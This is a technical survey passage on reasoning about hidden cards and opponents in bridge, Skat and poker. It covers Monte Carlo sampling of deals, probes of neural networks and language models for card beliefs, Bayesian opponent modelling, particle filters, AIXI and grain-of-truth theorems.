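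### Sampling complete deals

A program can avoid storing a distribution by repeatedly dealing out the unseen cards at random, consistent with what it has seen. It then analyses each deal as if all the cards were face up, averages the results for each possible move, and picks the move with the best average. This method, called perfect information Monte Carlo, lets a program use the same fast search techniques that work in chess.

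Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, applied the method to bridge, where a player called the declarer tries to win a promised number of tricks against two defenders. With at most 50 sampled deals per decision, GIB solved 100 of 180 problems in a commercial test set, while the rival program Bridge Baron solved 33. Ginsberg judged GIB's card play to be about as good as a human expert's. Cazenave and Ventos (2019), in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, still described the method as the state of the art in computer bridge.

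The face-up analysis misjudges the value of information, as an example from Ginsberg shows. The declarer has four lines of play, and either defender is equally likely to hold a missing queen. Line A works if West has the queen, and line B works if East has it. Line C postpones the guess, and line D works wherever the queen is. With the cards face up, the program always guesses correctly, so line C appears to succeed every time, when it really succeeds half the time. The program therefore chooses at random between C and D, and it has no reason to make a play that would locate the queen. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, call this error "strategy fusion", because the analysis uses a different strategy in each deal when the player would have to use the same one.

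In poker, the same analysis makes bluffing look pointless. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the jack, and player 1, who holds the queen or the king, has passed. With the cards face up, player 1 would call a bet with either card, so player 2 loses 2 chips by betting and 1 by passing. The program therefore never bluffs, no matter how many deals it samples.

Now suppose player 1, who can't see the jack, passes first with either card, then folds the queen to a bet and calls with the king. A bluff wins 1 chip against the queen and loses 2 against the king, for an average loss of half a chip. This is better than passing, which loses 1.

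The program can misjudge calling too. Suppose player 1 holds the queen, passes, and faces a bet. If the program ignores the bet as evidence about player 2's card and deals the jack and the king equally often, calling appears to gain 1 chip. That estimate is correct only against an opponent who always bluffs with the jack. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem non-locality, meaning that the value of a position depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards elsewhere in the game tree.

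These errors do less harm in bridge and Skat. Long and colleagues ran the method against equilibrium strategies in small artificial games and found that it did worst when the last move often decided the result. They also point out that every trick in a game like bridge reveals cards, whereas a poker bet reveals none directly. In Skat, they compared the method with computed solutions for deals still undecided with three tricks left, about 15 per cent of the total. It lost 0.42 tournament points in each of these deals through its mistakes, or about 11 points over a typical tournament of 180 deals, compared with a standard deviation of 778 points from chance.

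### Weighting the deals by the play so far

Rebstock and colleagues use the evidence from earlier actions to weight the sampled deals. They trained neural networks on human Skat games to predict what players do at each decision. For each sampled deal, they multiply the probabilities that the networks assign to the other players' actions so far. This applies the range update to whole deals, with the networks' predictions as σ.

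They tested the method in Kermit, then the strongest Skat program. It gained 10.4 tournament points per game over unweighted deals in suit games, where one suit and the jacks are trumps. It gained 6.3 points in null games, where the lone player must lose every trick, and 3.6 in grand games, where only the jacks are trumps. An earlier method predicted each card's location independently, so it could not represent a hand with exactly one of the two black jacks. The new method beat it by 2.3 points in suit games and 1.6 in null games, but its 0.6-point gain in grand games was not statistically significant. Each move took about five times as long.

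The standard version sampled 20,000 arrangements of the cards. A player who has seen only their own ten cards faces nearly 43 million possible arrangements, so the sample would include the true one less than once in 2,000 times. Leaving out the true deal does little harm if the best play is the same in the sampled deals. A wrong model of the other players is more dangerous, and Rebstock and colleagues warn that a clever opponent could play deceptively so that the model gives the wrong deals too much weight.

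Even perfect inference does not fix the flaw in the face-up analysis. Rebstock and colleagues also tested a cheating version that put all the probability on the true deal. It lost to the older card-by-card method by 3.3 points per game in suit games and 8.5 in grand games, though it won by 9.8 in null games. They do not explain this result. One possible reason is that the program planned as if its opponents could see all the cards, so it rejected plays that would have worked against opponents who couldn't.

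*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the point at which the search treats the hidden cards as known. This improved play most in games where strategy fusion matters a lot. Strong poker programs go further and use values that depend on both players' ranges.

### Looking for beliefs inside trained networks

A neural network trained on card games might learn to track hidden cards without explicit instruction. The next bet depends on those cards, so predicting it well requires taking their probabilities into account. Researchers look for estimates of the hidden cards in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from these activations.

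In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style transformer on more than two million text records of six-player no-limit hold'em hands generated by simple programs with varied playing styles. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the transformer's activations, identified the category of a player's hand about 80 per cent of the time, and a two-layer probe did so about 98 per cent of the time. Another two-layer probe estimated the player's equity, or chance of winning, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values.

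Neither result shows that the network tracks an opponent's range. The category of a hand depends only on the player's own cards and the shared cards. Equity also depends on the opponents' cards, but the player's own cards and the shared cards already predict much of it, so a correlation of 0.59 does not require any inference from the betting. Kamel and colleagues propose probing for ranges and editing them to see whether play changes, but they report no results from either test. They also prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in an exact belief, but this does not show that a trained network stores such a belief.

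A fair test also needs a baseline. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards and draws and discards in turn. The 13 cards that a linear probe rated most likely included 47 per cent of the opponent's hand, compared with 37 per cent for simple card counting. Some of this gain may come from cards the opponent had visibly picked up. The network receives these as input, but the baseline gives them no extra weight.

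*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses stricter controls. It tests probes on sequences from processes with hidden states, and repeats the tests with shuffled and random beliefs. It also compares the full sequences with sequences that keep only short-range patterns. For most processes, the probes eventually decoded beliefs better from the full sequences, which suggests that the activations held more than a summary of the most recent symbol.

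Even when a probe finds a real belief, the network may not use it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open-weight language models on a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players, twenty cards and up to three betting rounds. Probes identified an opponent's card more accurately than the models did when asked directly. However, by the third turn, the correlation between changes in the decoded beliefs and the correct Bayesian updates had fallen by more than half.

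Sobotka and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a stronger opposing card. If the model used this information, its bets should have moved closer to those it makes when the opponent really has such a card. For gpt-oss 20B, one of the models, this happened about half the time, no more often than by chance. The researchers note that the models may act on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

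In simpler repeated games, the three models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of cases by playing the best response to their own decoded beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues could not access the activations of a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, so they compared its play with the beliefs it stated. The gap between its beliefs and its play largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

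## Learning how an opponent plays

The range update requires the probability that the opponent takes each action with each hand. Against a stranger, a program has to learn these probabilities from the hands it plays. In principle, it assigns a prior probability to every possible opponent strategy β and, after each hand, multiplies that probability by the probability of the hand under β.

### What a finished hand reveals

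A hand that reaches a showdown gives complete evidence. The chances of the deal and of the player's own actions are the same whatever strategy the opponent uses, so they cancel when the program rescales the posterior. Suppose the opponent held cards D and took actions B₁ to B_k, and let Z_i stand for the shared cards and betting before action B_i. Southey and colleagues show that the likelihood reduces to

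P(showdown hand | β) ∝ Π_i β(B_i | Z_i, D)

If somebody folds, D stays hidden. The program then has to add up the same product over every hand D′ that the opponent could have held:

P(folded hand | β) ∝ Σ_D′ Π_i β(B_i | Z_i, D′)

Kuhn poker shows how much information a player loses when the opponent's card stays hidden. Suppose player 1 passes with the queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 always bets a king here and bets a jack with an unknown probability *b*, and player 1 initially considers every value of *b* from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the initial estimate of *b* is 1/2. If player 1 calls and sees a jack, the likelihood is proportional to *b* and the estimate rises to 2/3. If player 1 calls and sees a king, the likelihood does not depend on *b* and the estimate stays at 1/2. If player 1 folds without seeing the card, the likelihood is proportional to 1 + *b* and the estimate rises to 5/9.

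Player 1 still learns something when folding, because a frequent bluffer bets more often. But 5/9 is the average of the two results a call could have produced, weighted by their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1 never learns which result the call would have produced.

### A prior made of counts

To model a whole strategy, the program needs a prior that it can store and update at every information set. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which is specified by one positive count for each action. If the counts for two actions are *a* and *b*, the density at probability *p* for the first action is proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1), and the estimate of *p* is a/(a + b). Seeing the first action multiplies the density by *p*, which raises the first exponent by one, so the program updates the distribution by adding one to that action's count.

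The starting counts work like imaginary past observations, and larger counts make the estimate change more slowly. With counts of 4 and 9, observing the first action once more raises its estimated probability from 0.308 to 0.357. With counts of 40 and 90, the same observation raises it only to 0.313. For Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues gave folding, calling and raising a count of 2 each at every information set, and treated the information sets as independent.

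If every hand ended with the cards face up, an exact Bayesian player could model an opponent in Leduc poker by keeping a few hundred counts of the opponent's actions.

### One unseen card

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) uses a small game to illustrate learning about an opponent whose card stays hidden. The opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, and makes either a big bet or a small one. The prior counts are 10 big bets and 3 small ones with a king, and 4 big bets and 9 small ones with a jack. The estimated chance of a big bet is therefore 10/13 = 0.769 with a king and 4/13 = 0.308 with a jack.

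The opponent now makes a big bet and the player never sees the card. Either the king's count should go up to 11 or the jack's should go up to 5, and the program does not know which. It has to keep both tables. The prior made a big bet with a king 10/4 times as likely as one with a jack, so the table with the extra king gets weight 10/14 and the table with the extra jack gets 4/14. The new estimate for the jack is

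(10/14)(4/13) + (4/14)(5/14) = 0.322

If the player had seen a jack, the estimate would have been 0.357. The posterior is now a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one, and each further unseen card splits every table in the mixture again.

After a second big bet with the card again unseen, there are four explanations: two kings, a king then a jack, a jack then a king, and two jacks. The middle two lead to the same table, so the program can merge them, but the merged table's weight must be the sum of their weights.

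| Source of the two big bets | Number of orders | Prior probability of each order | Weight | Estimate for the jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kings | 1 | 10/13 × 11/14 = 0.604 | 0.604 | 4/13 |
| One king, one jack | 2 | 10/13 × 4/13 = 0.237 | 0.473 | 5/14 |
| Two jacks | 1 | 4/13 × 5/14 = 0.110 | 0.110 | 6/15 |

(These leave out the factor of 1/4 for the deals, which is the same in every row.) The weighted average of the last column is 0.336.

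If *i* of *t* big bets were made with a jack, they could have occurred in C(t, i) different orders, where C(t, i) is the binomial coefficient. The small bets need a coefficient of the same kind. Ganzfried and Sun's formula omits these coefficients, even in the latest version of the paper, from June 2018. As printed, it gives 0.331 after two big bets instead of 0.336. After a single observation every coefficient is 1, so the figure of 0.322 is correct either way. The error grows with the number of observations, and after ten big bets in a row the formula gives 0.343 instead of 0.445. It puts far too little weight on explanations in which only some of the bets were made with a jack, which are not especially likely individually but are very numerous.

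### Responding to the average

The program can respond to this mixture as it would to the average opponent, by the theorem mentioned earlier.

Describe the opponent's strategy by its sequence-form weights y₁, y₂ and so on, each of which is the product of the opponent's probabilities along one line of play. Once the player has fixed a strategy, the expected payoff is a weighted sum Σ_j c_j y_j, where the numbers c_j depend on the deal, the chips and the player's strategy but not on the opponent's. Averaging over the posterior gives

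E[Σ_j c_j y_j] = Σ_j c_j E[y_j]

The right-hand side is the payoff against a single opponent whose weights are the posterior means. The equality holds for every strategy the player can choose, so the best strategy against that opponent also has the highest expected payoff under the full posterior.

In the king-or-jack game, the opponent acts once per hand, so the weights are the betting probabilities. After one big bet with the card unseen, the estimated probability of betting big is 0.781 with a king and 0.322 with a jack. The probability that the next big bet comes from a king is therefore 0.781/(0.781 + 0.322) = 0.708, down from 0.714 before any observation. A big bet is now slightly weaker evidence of a king because the opponent seems a little more inclined to bet big with either card.

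When a hand involves several decisions, the program must average a product of probabilities. If the priors are independent and the player sees every card, this average equals the product of the separate averages, which the program can calculate from the counts alone. The equality fails when a card stays hidden, because all the opponent's actions in that hand depend on the same unseen card. The program then has to average the products directly.

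### Is the exact posterior out of reach?

Southey and colleagues wrote in 2005 that a program could compute the posterior exactly for Dirichlet priors, but that this would take a lot of computation except in small games with few observations. They gave no algorithm. They were right that an exact answer exists, because multiplying out the sums over unseen cards always leaves a finite number of terms, and each term is a table of counts with a known integral. Ganzfried and Sun dispute the 2005 claim and present their own method as the first exact one for a natural class of games with hidden information. Their contribution was to write out the terms and run the calculation for games in which the opponent makes a single decision.

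The number of terms in their sum grows exponentially with the number of private hands. With 25 big bets and 25 small ones, there are 26 × 26 = 676 ways to divide the bets between two hands. For ten hands there are C(34, 9)², or about 2.8 × 10^15, which looks like too many to compute.

It isn't, because a program can compute the sum without listing its terms. Let A_h(i, j) be the prior probability that an opponent who holds hand *h* makes a given sequence of *i* big bets and *j* small ones, and let w_h(i, j) = A_h(i, j)/(i! j!). The program starts with the table of these values for the first hand and brings in the others one at a time:

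W_h(I, J) = Σ_i Σ_j W_{h−1}(I − i, J − j) w_h(i, j)

Here W_h(I, J) is the total weight of all the ways in which the first *h* hands could account for *I* big bets and *J* small ones. The operation is a convolution, which also gives the distribution of the total of several dice without listing every roll. The factorials supply the binomial coefficients. To estimate the chance of a big bet with a particular hand, the program multiplies that hand's entries by the hand's updated estimate, repeats the sum, and divides by the original total.

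With 25 bets of each size, adding one hand takes 351² = 123,201 multiplications. Ten hands take about 1.1 million, and 1,225 hands take about 150 million. Finding the estimates for all the hands takes roughly three times as much computation. A laptop could do this between deals. The exponential number of terms is therefore not the reason the exact posterior is infeasible.

The shortcut relies on the odds of each deal always being the same, as they are in the king-or-jack game. In hold'em, the odds of the opponent holding particular cards depend on the player's own cards. A player who held the ace of spades knows that the opponent did not, so two identical-looking big bets can have different possible explanations, and the program cannot count them in one total. It needs a separate total for each set of deal odds, and each total adds a dimension to the table.

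Hands with several decisions also add dimensions to the table, because each distinct line of betting needs its own total. If the record contains ten such lines, each seen five times, the table has 6^10 cells, about 60 million. Adding one more hand then takes 21^10 multiplications, about 17 trillion.

The sum also separates into one part per hand only if the prior does. If, under the prior, a player who bluffs with a jack probably bluffs with a ten as well, the weight for one hand depends on how the player acts with the other, and the program can no longer handle the hands one at a time.

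### Why the prior has to link situations

Independent priors keep the calculation manageable, but a hold'em program that used them would learn almost nothing. It could not use what the opponent did with one hand on one board to predict play with any other, and the same situation almost never recurs. A player can see about 56 billion combinations of private and shared cards by the river, and playing that many hands at a thousand a day would take some 150,000 years. Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits reduces the number by at most a factor of 24. Only the decisions before the flop recur often enough for counting to be of much use.

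Southey and colleagues therefore used a different prior for Texas hold'em. An expert defined a model in which ten numbers determine a complete strategy. Five describe the opponent: how strong a hand they need to open the betting, how strong a hand they need to raise, how often they bluff and how often they fold compared with game-theoretic play, and how often they play a strong hand slowly. The other five describe how the opponent thinks the player plays. The prior gives each number a bell-shaped distribution, and the expert chose its average and spread.

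Under this prior, one revealed bluff changes the estimate for every situation in which the opponent could bluff. However, the program can only find strategies that the expert's model can represent. There is also no table of counts to update, so Southey and colleagues used sampling instead.

### Three sampled substitutes

Before a match, the program draws a large number of complete strategies from the prior. After each hand, it multiplies each sampled strategy's weight by the probability of that hand under that strategy, summing over the opponent's possible cards if they stayed hidden. The computation per hand is the same however long the match lasts. Southey and colleagues used these weights in three ways.

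The approximate Bayesian best response replies to the weighted average of all the samples, and approaches the exact rule as the number of samples grows. The maximum a posteriori response replies only to the sample with the largest weight. Thompson sampling, named after a 1933 proposal by William Thompson, picks one sample at random for each hand, with probability proportional to its weight, and replies to that sample.

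Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker assigns probability 0.6 to an opponent who never bluffs with the jack and 0.4 to one who always does. Averaged over these beliefs, the opponent bluffs with the jack 40 per cent of the time, which is above the break-even rate of one third. The Bayesian best response is therefore to call with the queen, which gains an average of 1/7 of a chip per bet compared with folding. Responding only to the most probable strategy means always folding, which gains nothing. Thompson sampling calls 40 per cent of the time, for an average gain of about 0.06 of a chip.

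Thompson sampling's occasional calls reveal cards, so the program learns sooner which opponent it faces, a compensating benefit that this calculation leaves out. A program that always acts on the hypothesis it rates most probable may never collect the evidence that would overturn it.

### The experiments of 2005

Southey and colleagues tested all three methods in Leduc hold'em with 1,000 sampled strategies, averaging over 1,000 matches of 200 hands each. They chose short matches because people rarely play more than a few hundred hands against a program. In the first test, they drew each opponent from the same prior that the programs used, which they acknowledge is the best case for a Bayesian method. All three won at similar rates, and all clearly beat a version of Vexbot, a leading program of the time that estimates the opponent's habits from observed frequencies, without a prior.

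Against an opponent playing a Nash equilibrium, the three methods again did about equally well, and slightly better than Vexbot. Nobody can win against such an opponent on average, so this test measures how much a program loses by modelling when there is nothing to exploit. Vexbot had difficulty because its model could predict results that no strategy could produce, such as the opponent always having the winning hand at a showdown. It then folded too often and missed the showdowns that would have corrected the model. *Using State Estimation for Dynamic Agent Modelling* (Bard, 2008) reports that Vexbot's successor needed between 20,000 and 175,000 hands to break even against one fixed program in hold'em.

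In the matches against the equilibrium player, one of the 1,000 samples came to outweigh all the others in fewer than 20 hands. From then on, the average of the samples, the most probable sample and a random draw were nearly the same strategy, which explains why the three methods performed similarly without their being equally skilled. Small differences in fit accumulate quickly. If one sample gives each of 40 observed actions a probability 1.2 times as high as another does, it ends up almost 1,500 times as probable.

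The exact posterior would have been much less concentrated. An opponent in Leduc has 144 information sets, and after 20 hands most of them have not come up, so their counts are still at the starting values. The program had settled on the least bad of its 1,000 sampled strategies and adopted that strategy's arbitrary behaviour for the information sets that had not come up. Southey and colleagues note that larger samples would lessen the effect, but the space of strategies is so large that no sample small enough to compute with would cover it.

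In Texas hold'em they tested only Thompson sampling, using the expert's prior, over 280 matches. It performed about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match, even though the opponents were drawn from that same prior. The sample was thin here as well, since even a grid with two values for each of ten parameters has 1,024 points.

### The comparison of 2018

Ganzfried and Sun compared the three sampled methods with the exact response in a simplified game in which the opponent's cards are never shown. The exact response earned the most, followed by the sampled Bayesian best response. But no method earned more after many observations than at the start.

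Symmetry can account for this. If every hand is equally likely, the prior has the same counts for each, and no card ever appears, then nothing in the evidence distinguishes one hand from another. The program can learn that the opponent makes big bets 70 per cent of the time. It cannot learn whether kings or jacks are behind them, so it goes on believing that a big bet says nothing about the card, and its reply never changes. (The missing binomial coefficients would do no harm in this case, since the faulty formula is symmetric too.)

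Sampling can make this problem worse. A random set of strategies is never perfectly symmetric, so the sampled strategy that best matches the overall rate of big bets will divide those bets between kings and jacks in some accidental proportion. As the record grows, a sampled method assigns more probability to that strategy. The comparison is therefore good evidence against small samples, but it hardly tests whether exact Bayesian learning is worthwhile. To test that, the program needs either some showdowns or a prior that already distinguishes strong hands from weak ones.

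### Starting from an equilibrium

In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) used the sampled Bayesian best response in three-player Kuhn poker, a four-card game in which cards are revealed only at a showdown. Their program played 3,000-hand matches against ten programs written by students for a class and three exact equilibrium strategies. It followed an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands, then played a best response to its model of the opponents. Its prior was a Dirichlet distribution centred on an equilibrium strategy, with every probability first adjusted to lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

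The program finished first of the fourteen, winning 48 thousandths of a chip per hand, while the best equilibrium strategy won 37. When Ganzfried and colleagues replaced its prior with counts of 2 for every action, as in the Leduc experiment, it lost 54 and finished second to last. Every decision in this game has two actions, so the counts in both priors added up to 4. The priors were therefore equally quick to change, and the difference in results came entirely from where they were centred.

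The difference was probably this large partly because the sample contained only ten strategies for each opponent in each seat. Strategies scattered around an equilibrium are all reasonably sensible, so a poor choice among them does little harm, whereas those scattered around random play are mostly unlike anything a real opponent would do. Results improved steadily with more samples, but with two opponents the program has to weigh every pair of strategies, so ten times as many samples for each opponent means a hundred times as many pairs. The program also averages each of an opponent's decisions separately, a shortcut that does not give quite the exact reply in a game where a player can pass and later call.

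In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) modelled limit hold'em opponents by starting from a precomputed equilibrium, without computing a full posterior. Their program looks for the strategy closest to the equilibrium that matches the opponent's observed action frequencies, then plays a best response to it. This did better than equilibrium play against several of the weakest programs from the annual computer poker competition. In situations the program has never seen, the equilibrium provides a plausible default, which is much of what a linked prior has to do.

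### How long two numbers take to learn

Even a very small model of an opponent can take many hands to estimate. In two-player Kuhn poker, once one removes the actions that are never better than an alternative, player 2's strategy consists of two numbers: the chance of calling a bet with the queen and the chance of bluffing with the jack. Player 1's best response is to bluff with the jack if player 2 calls less than a third of the time, call with the queen if player 2 bluffs more than a third of the time, and bet the king if player 2 calls more often than they bluff. Only six combinations of these three conditions can occur, so player 1 needs to find the best of six responses rather than the exact numbers.

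Hoehn (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game*, tested a modelling program against opponents with fixed strategies and found that it often failed to discover the best reply. One of these opponents bluffs with 2/7 of their jacks, just below the 1/3 threshold above which player 1 should call with a queen. Player 1 would have to observe about 360 jacks to separate the two rates by two standard errors. Player 2 receives a jack in one hand out of three, so this would take over a thousand hands even if every jack were visible. Calling with the queen by mistake costs 1/42 of a chip per hand, or nearly 5 chips over a 200-hand match, compared with the roughly 11 chips that player 1 loses in such a match by playing the equilibrium strategy.

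### Opponents who change

All the methods so far assume that the opponent's strategy stays the same, but a real opponent may change it before the program has finished learning. In their 2005 Leduc experiments, Southey and colleagues also ran the programs against Vexbot, which adapts as it plays. The approximate Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the other two methods. Southey and colleagues suggest that the posterior never settled, so the program was replying to several very different strategies at once.

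One simple remedy is to let old observations fade, as Vexbot does. Bard and Bowling (2007), in *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker*, instead included change in the model itself, and Bard tested the approach at length in two-player Kuhn poker. A particle filter represents the posterior by a set of guesses, called particles, each of which is a pair of values for player 2's two numbers. After every hand the program does three things:

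1. It moves the particles in the way it thinks opponents change. In the switching model, each particle has a small chance of jumping to a random new strategy. In the drifting model, each takes a small random step.
2. It weights each particle by the probability of the hand just played, summing over unseen cards. If player 1 bet with a king and player 2 folded, for instance, player 2 had either a jack, which always folds, or a queen, which folds with probability 1 − η, where η is the particle's chance of calling. The weight is 1 + (1 − η).
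3. It draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, so that likely guesses multiply and unlikely ones die out.

The program then plays a best response to the average of the particles. Because player 2 acts only once, this is the exact reply to the set of particles for one hand, but it leaves out the value of what a call might reveal. To include that value, the program would have to plan across hands. Bard counts 16 ways a hand can end from one player's point of view, so a plan for ten hands would involve 16^10, or about a trillion, possible records.

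Moving the particles also protects against the collapse that Southey and colleagues saw, because it keeps adding new guesses near the good ones, whereas the static methods never replace their original samples. If the particles move too little, the redrawing step leaves many copies of a few guesses, and the filter becomes overconfident in the same way.

Bard ran the particle filter as player 1, with 1,000 particles, in matches of 1,000 hands. Over a match of that length, equilibrium play would lose about 56 chips, and a fixed reply to the average of all possible opponents would break even. When the filter had the right model of how the opponent changed, it won chips against all nine test opponents, from one who never changed to one who switched strategy every ten hands on average. When its model assumed a switch once in 500 hands and the opponent switched once in ten, it lost a few chips but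 still did over 48 chips better than equilibrium play.

The program can also learn the rate of change. Each particle keeps its own counts of how often the strategy has switched and how often it has stayed the same, starting at 1 and 30, and the program updates them the same way it updates the counts for bets. With this addition, a filter designed for switching when the opponent drifted, or for drift when the opponent switched, did at most 9 chips per match worse than one designed for the right kind of change.

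None of these opponents adapted to player 1's play. Every version of the filter lost chips against one that did, a program using a regret-minimisation method called Exp3, though far fewer than an equilibrium strategy would have lost. Much of this loss may have been unavoidable, since even a player who knew Exp3's exact probabilities before every hand would have lost about 5 to 8 chips.

The filter needs few particles in this game. Bard found little improvement beyond 500, and ten were enough to do better than equilibrium play against the opponents who ignored player 1. But the number needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. At ten values per dimension, covering Kuhn poker's two dimensions takes 100 particles, and covering the ten-dimensional prior for hold'em would take ten billion.

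Bard points to robotics for a possible way around this. A robot can map 50,000 landmarks while tracking its own position because, once its path is known, the landmarks are independent and the program can estimate each one separately. An opponent's habits are harder to separate. Every folded hand makes the probabilities for all the cards the opponent might have held depend on one another, and in hold'em the prior has to include such dependence before any hands are played.

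## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule moves probability among the hypotheses an agent starts with but cannot add new ones. Bayesian methods therefore usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent gives positive probability. Bard's particle filter won chips when this condition roughly held, but lost chips to Exp3, which adapted in a way the filter did not model.

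The condition is slightly looser for a prior over a continuous quantity. A prior made of counts gives probability zero to any exact bluffing rate, such as one third, but positive probability to every interval around that rate. If player 2 bluffs one third of the time and player 1 sees enough jacks, the estimate converges to one third. More data does not help if no setting of the model comes close to how the opponent plays.

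The obvious remedy is to start with more hypotheses.

### A prior over every computable environment

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in the early 2000s, takes this remedy as far as it can go. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. At each step *t* it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *x*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. If it plans *m* steps ahead, it chooses

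a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{x_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{x_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) Σ_ρ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x_1 … x_{t+m} | a_1 … a_{t+m})

The last sum runs over the environments ρ, and K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ρ. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 110 bits long. The alternating maxima and sums are the same expectimax calculation that Southey and colleagues described for poker, so AIXI applies the exact Bayesian rule with a very broad prior.

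No computer can evaluate this formula, because no general method can find K(ρ). Finding it means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any environment that contains another AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable environments and such an environment is not computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that this is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

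### The approximation that played Kuhn poker

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2009) describes a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. It replaces the class of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from a limited number of earlier bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a chosen depth, with more weight on smaller trees. It computes this average exactly, in time proportional to the depth. To plan, the agent samples possible futures instead of working through all of them.

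In the Kuhn poker test, the program played second against an opponent with a fixed equilibrium strategy. It had to learn the rules from the bits it received. Each hand took eight bits, and the program could look back 42 bits, or about five hands. Against such an opponent, player 2 can earn at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, or about 0.056. After five million hands of experience, the program earned 0.06, rounded to two decimal places. Tic-tac-toe needed a tenth as much experience. At the 0.1 seconds per decision that Veness and colleagues list, five million decisions would take almost six days.

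The test was easier than it may appear, because against an equilibrium player 1, player 2 earns the same whether or not they bluff with the jack or call with the queen. The program could therefore reach 1/18 without learning how often to bluff, provided it avoided plain mistakes such as folding a king. The measurement was also rough. Veness and colleagues evaluated play over 5,000 hands, and since a player wins or loses at least one chip on every hand, the standard error was at least 0.014. The opponent never changed, so a small suffix tree could describe the whole environment, and the experiment tested how fast the program learned when realizability held.

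Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran the approximation on Kuhn poker, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors and a small grid maze. They compared it with a program that uses the same kind of tree to predict its own future rewards without sampling futures. The new program earned more in all three when computing time was limited, though the older one can play optimally given orders of magnitude more computation. Kim and Lee also proved that an idealised version of their agent eventually plays almost optimally, provided its hypotheses include the true distribution of its future rewards. That distribution depends on the agent's future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the condition refers back to the agent. The same circularity arises whenever two learning players face each other.

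### A grain of truth

Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly, and each learns about the other by Bayes' rule. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that both will eventually predict the course of play accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player has to know their own payoffs and play a best response to their beliefs. The beliefs must also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small.

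A small probability is enough because a Bayesian forecast is a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. If a player gives the true strategy a prior probability of 1/1,000, the player's forecast gives any record of play at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the true strategy gives it. If the true strategy gave the observed action twice the probability that the forecast did in every round, the ratio would be 1,024 after ten rounds, which exceeds the limit of 1,000. Errors of that size must therefore become rare.

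Leike and colleagues illustrate the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their example uses the strategies "cooperate until round *t*, or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", for every value of *t* including never. If a player believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies, the best reply is also one of them. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth about each other. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may not be on the list, so a grain of truth is no longer guaranteed.

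In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, use a version of this game to explain a difficulty that John Nachbar had found in the 1990s. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and starts with a uniform prior over the bias. If player A, who wants to match, has seen B show heads six times in ten rounds, A estimates the chance of heads at 7/12 and does best to show heads for certain. B reasons the same way and also picks one side for certain. Each player's next move is therefore fixed by the history, a kind of strategy that neither player's hypotheses include.

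If two exact Bayesian poker players each had a prior over only fixed strategies, both priors would exclude the opponent's actual strategy, because each player's best response would change as its posterior changed.

Nachbar turned this difficulty into a general theorem about games such as matching pennies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it as four properties that no class of strategies can have together:

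- Players who consider the class learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For each randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks an action to which the randomised one gives more than a fixed minimum probability.
- The class always contains a nearly best response.

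### Rational players who never learn to predict

Foster and Young's own theorem makes no assumption about the players' priors or whether they use Bayes' rule. It does assume that each player's payoffs change slightly at random before the first round, by amounts drawn from a continuous range, and that neither player learns the other's payoffs. In their example, the players bet small prizes, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

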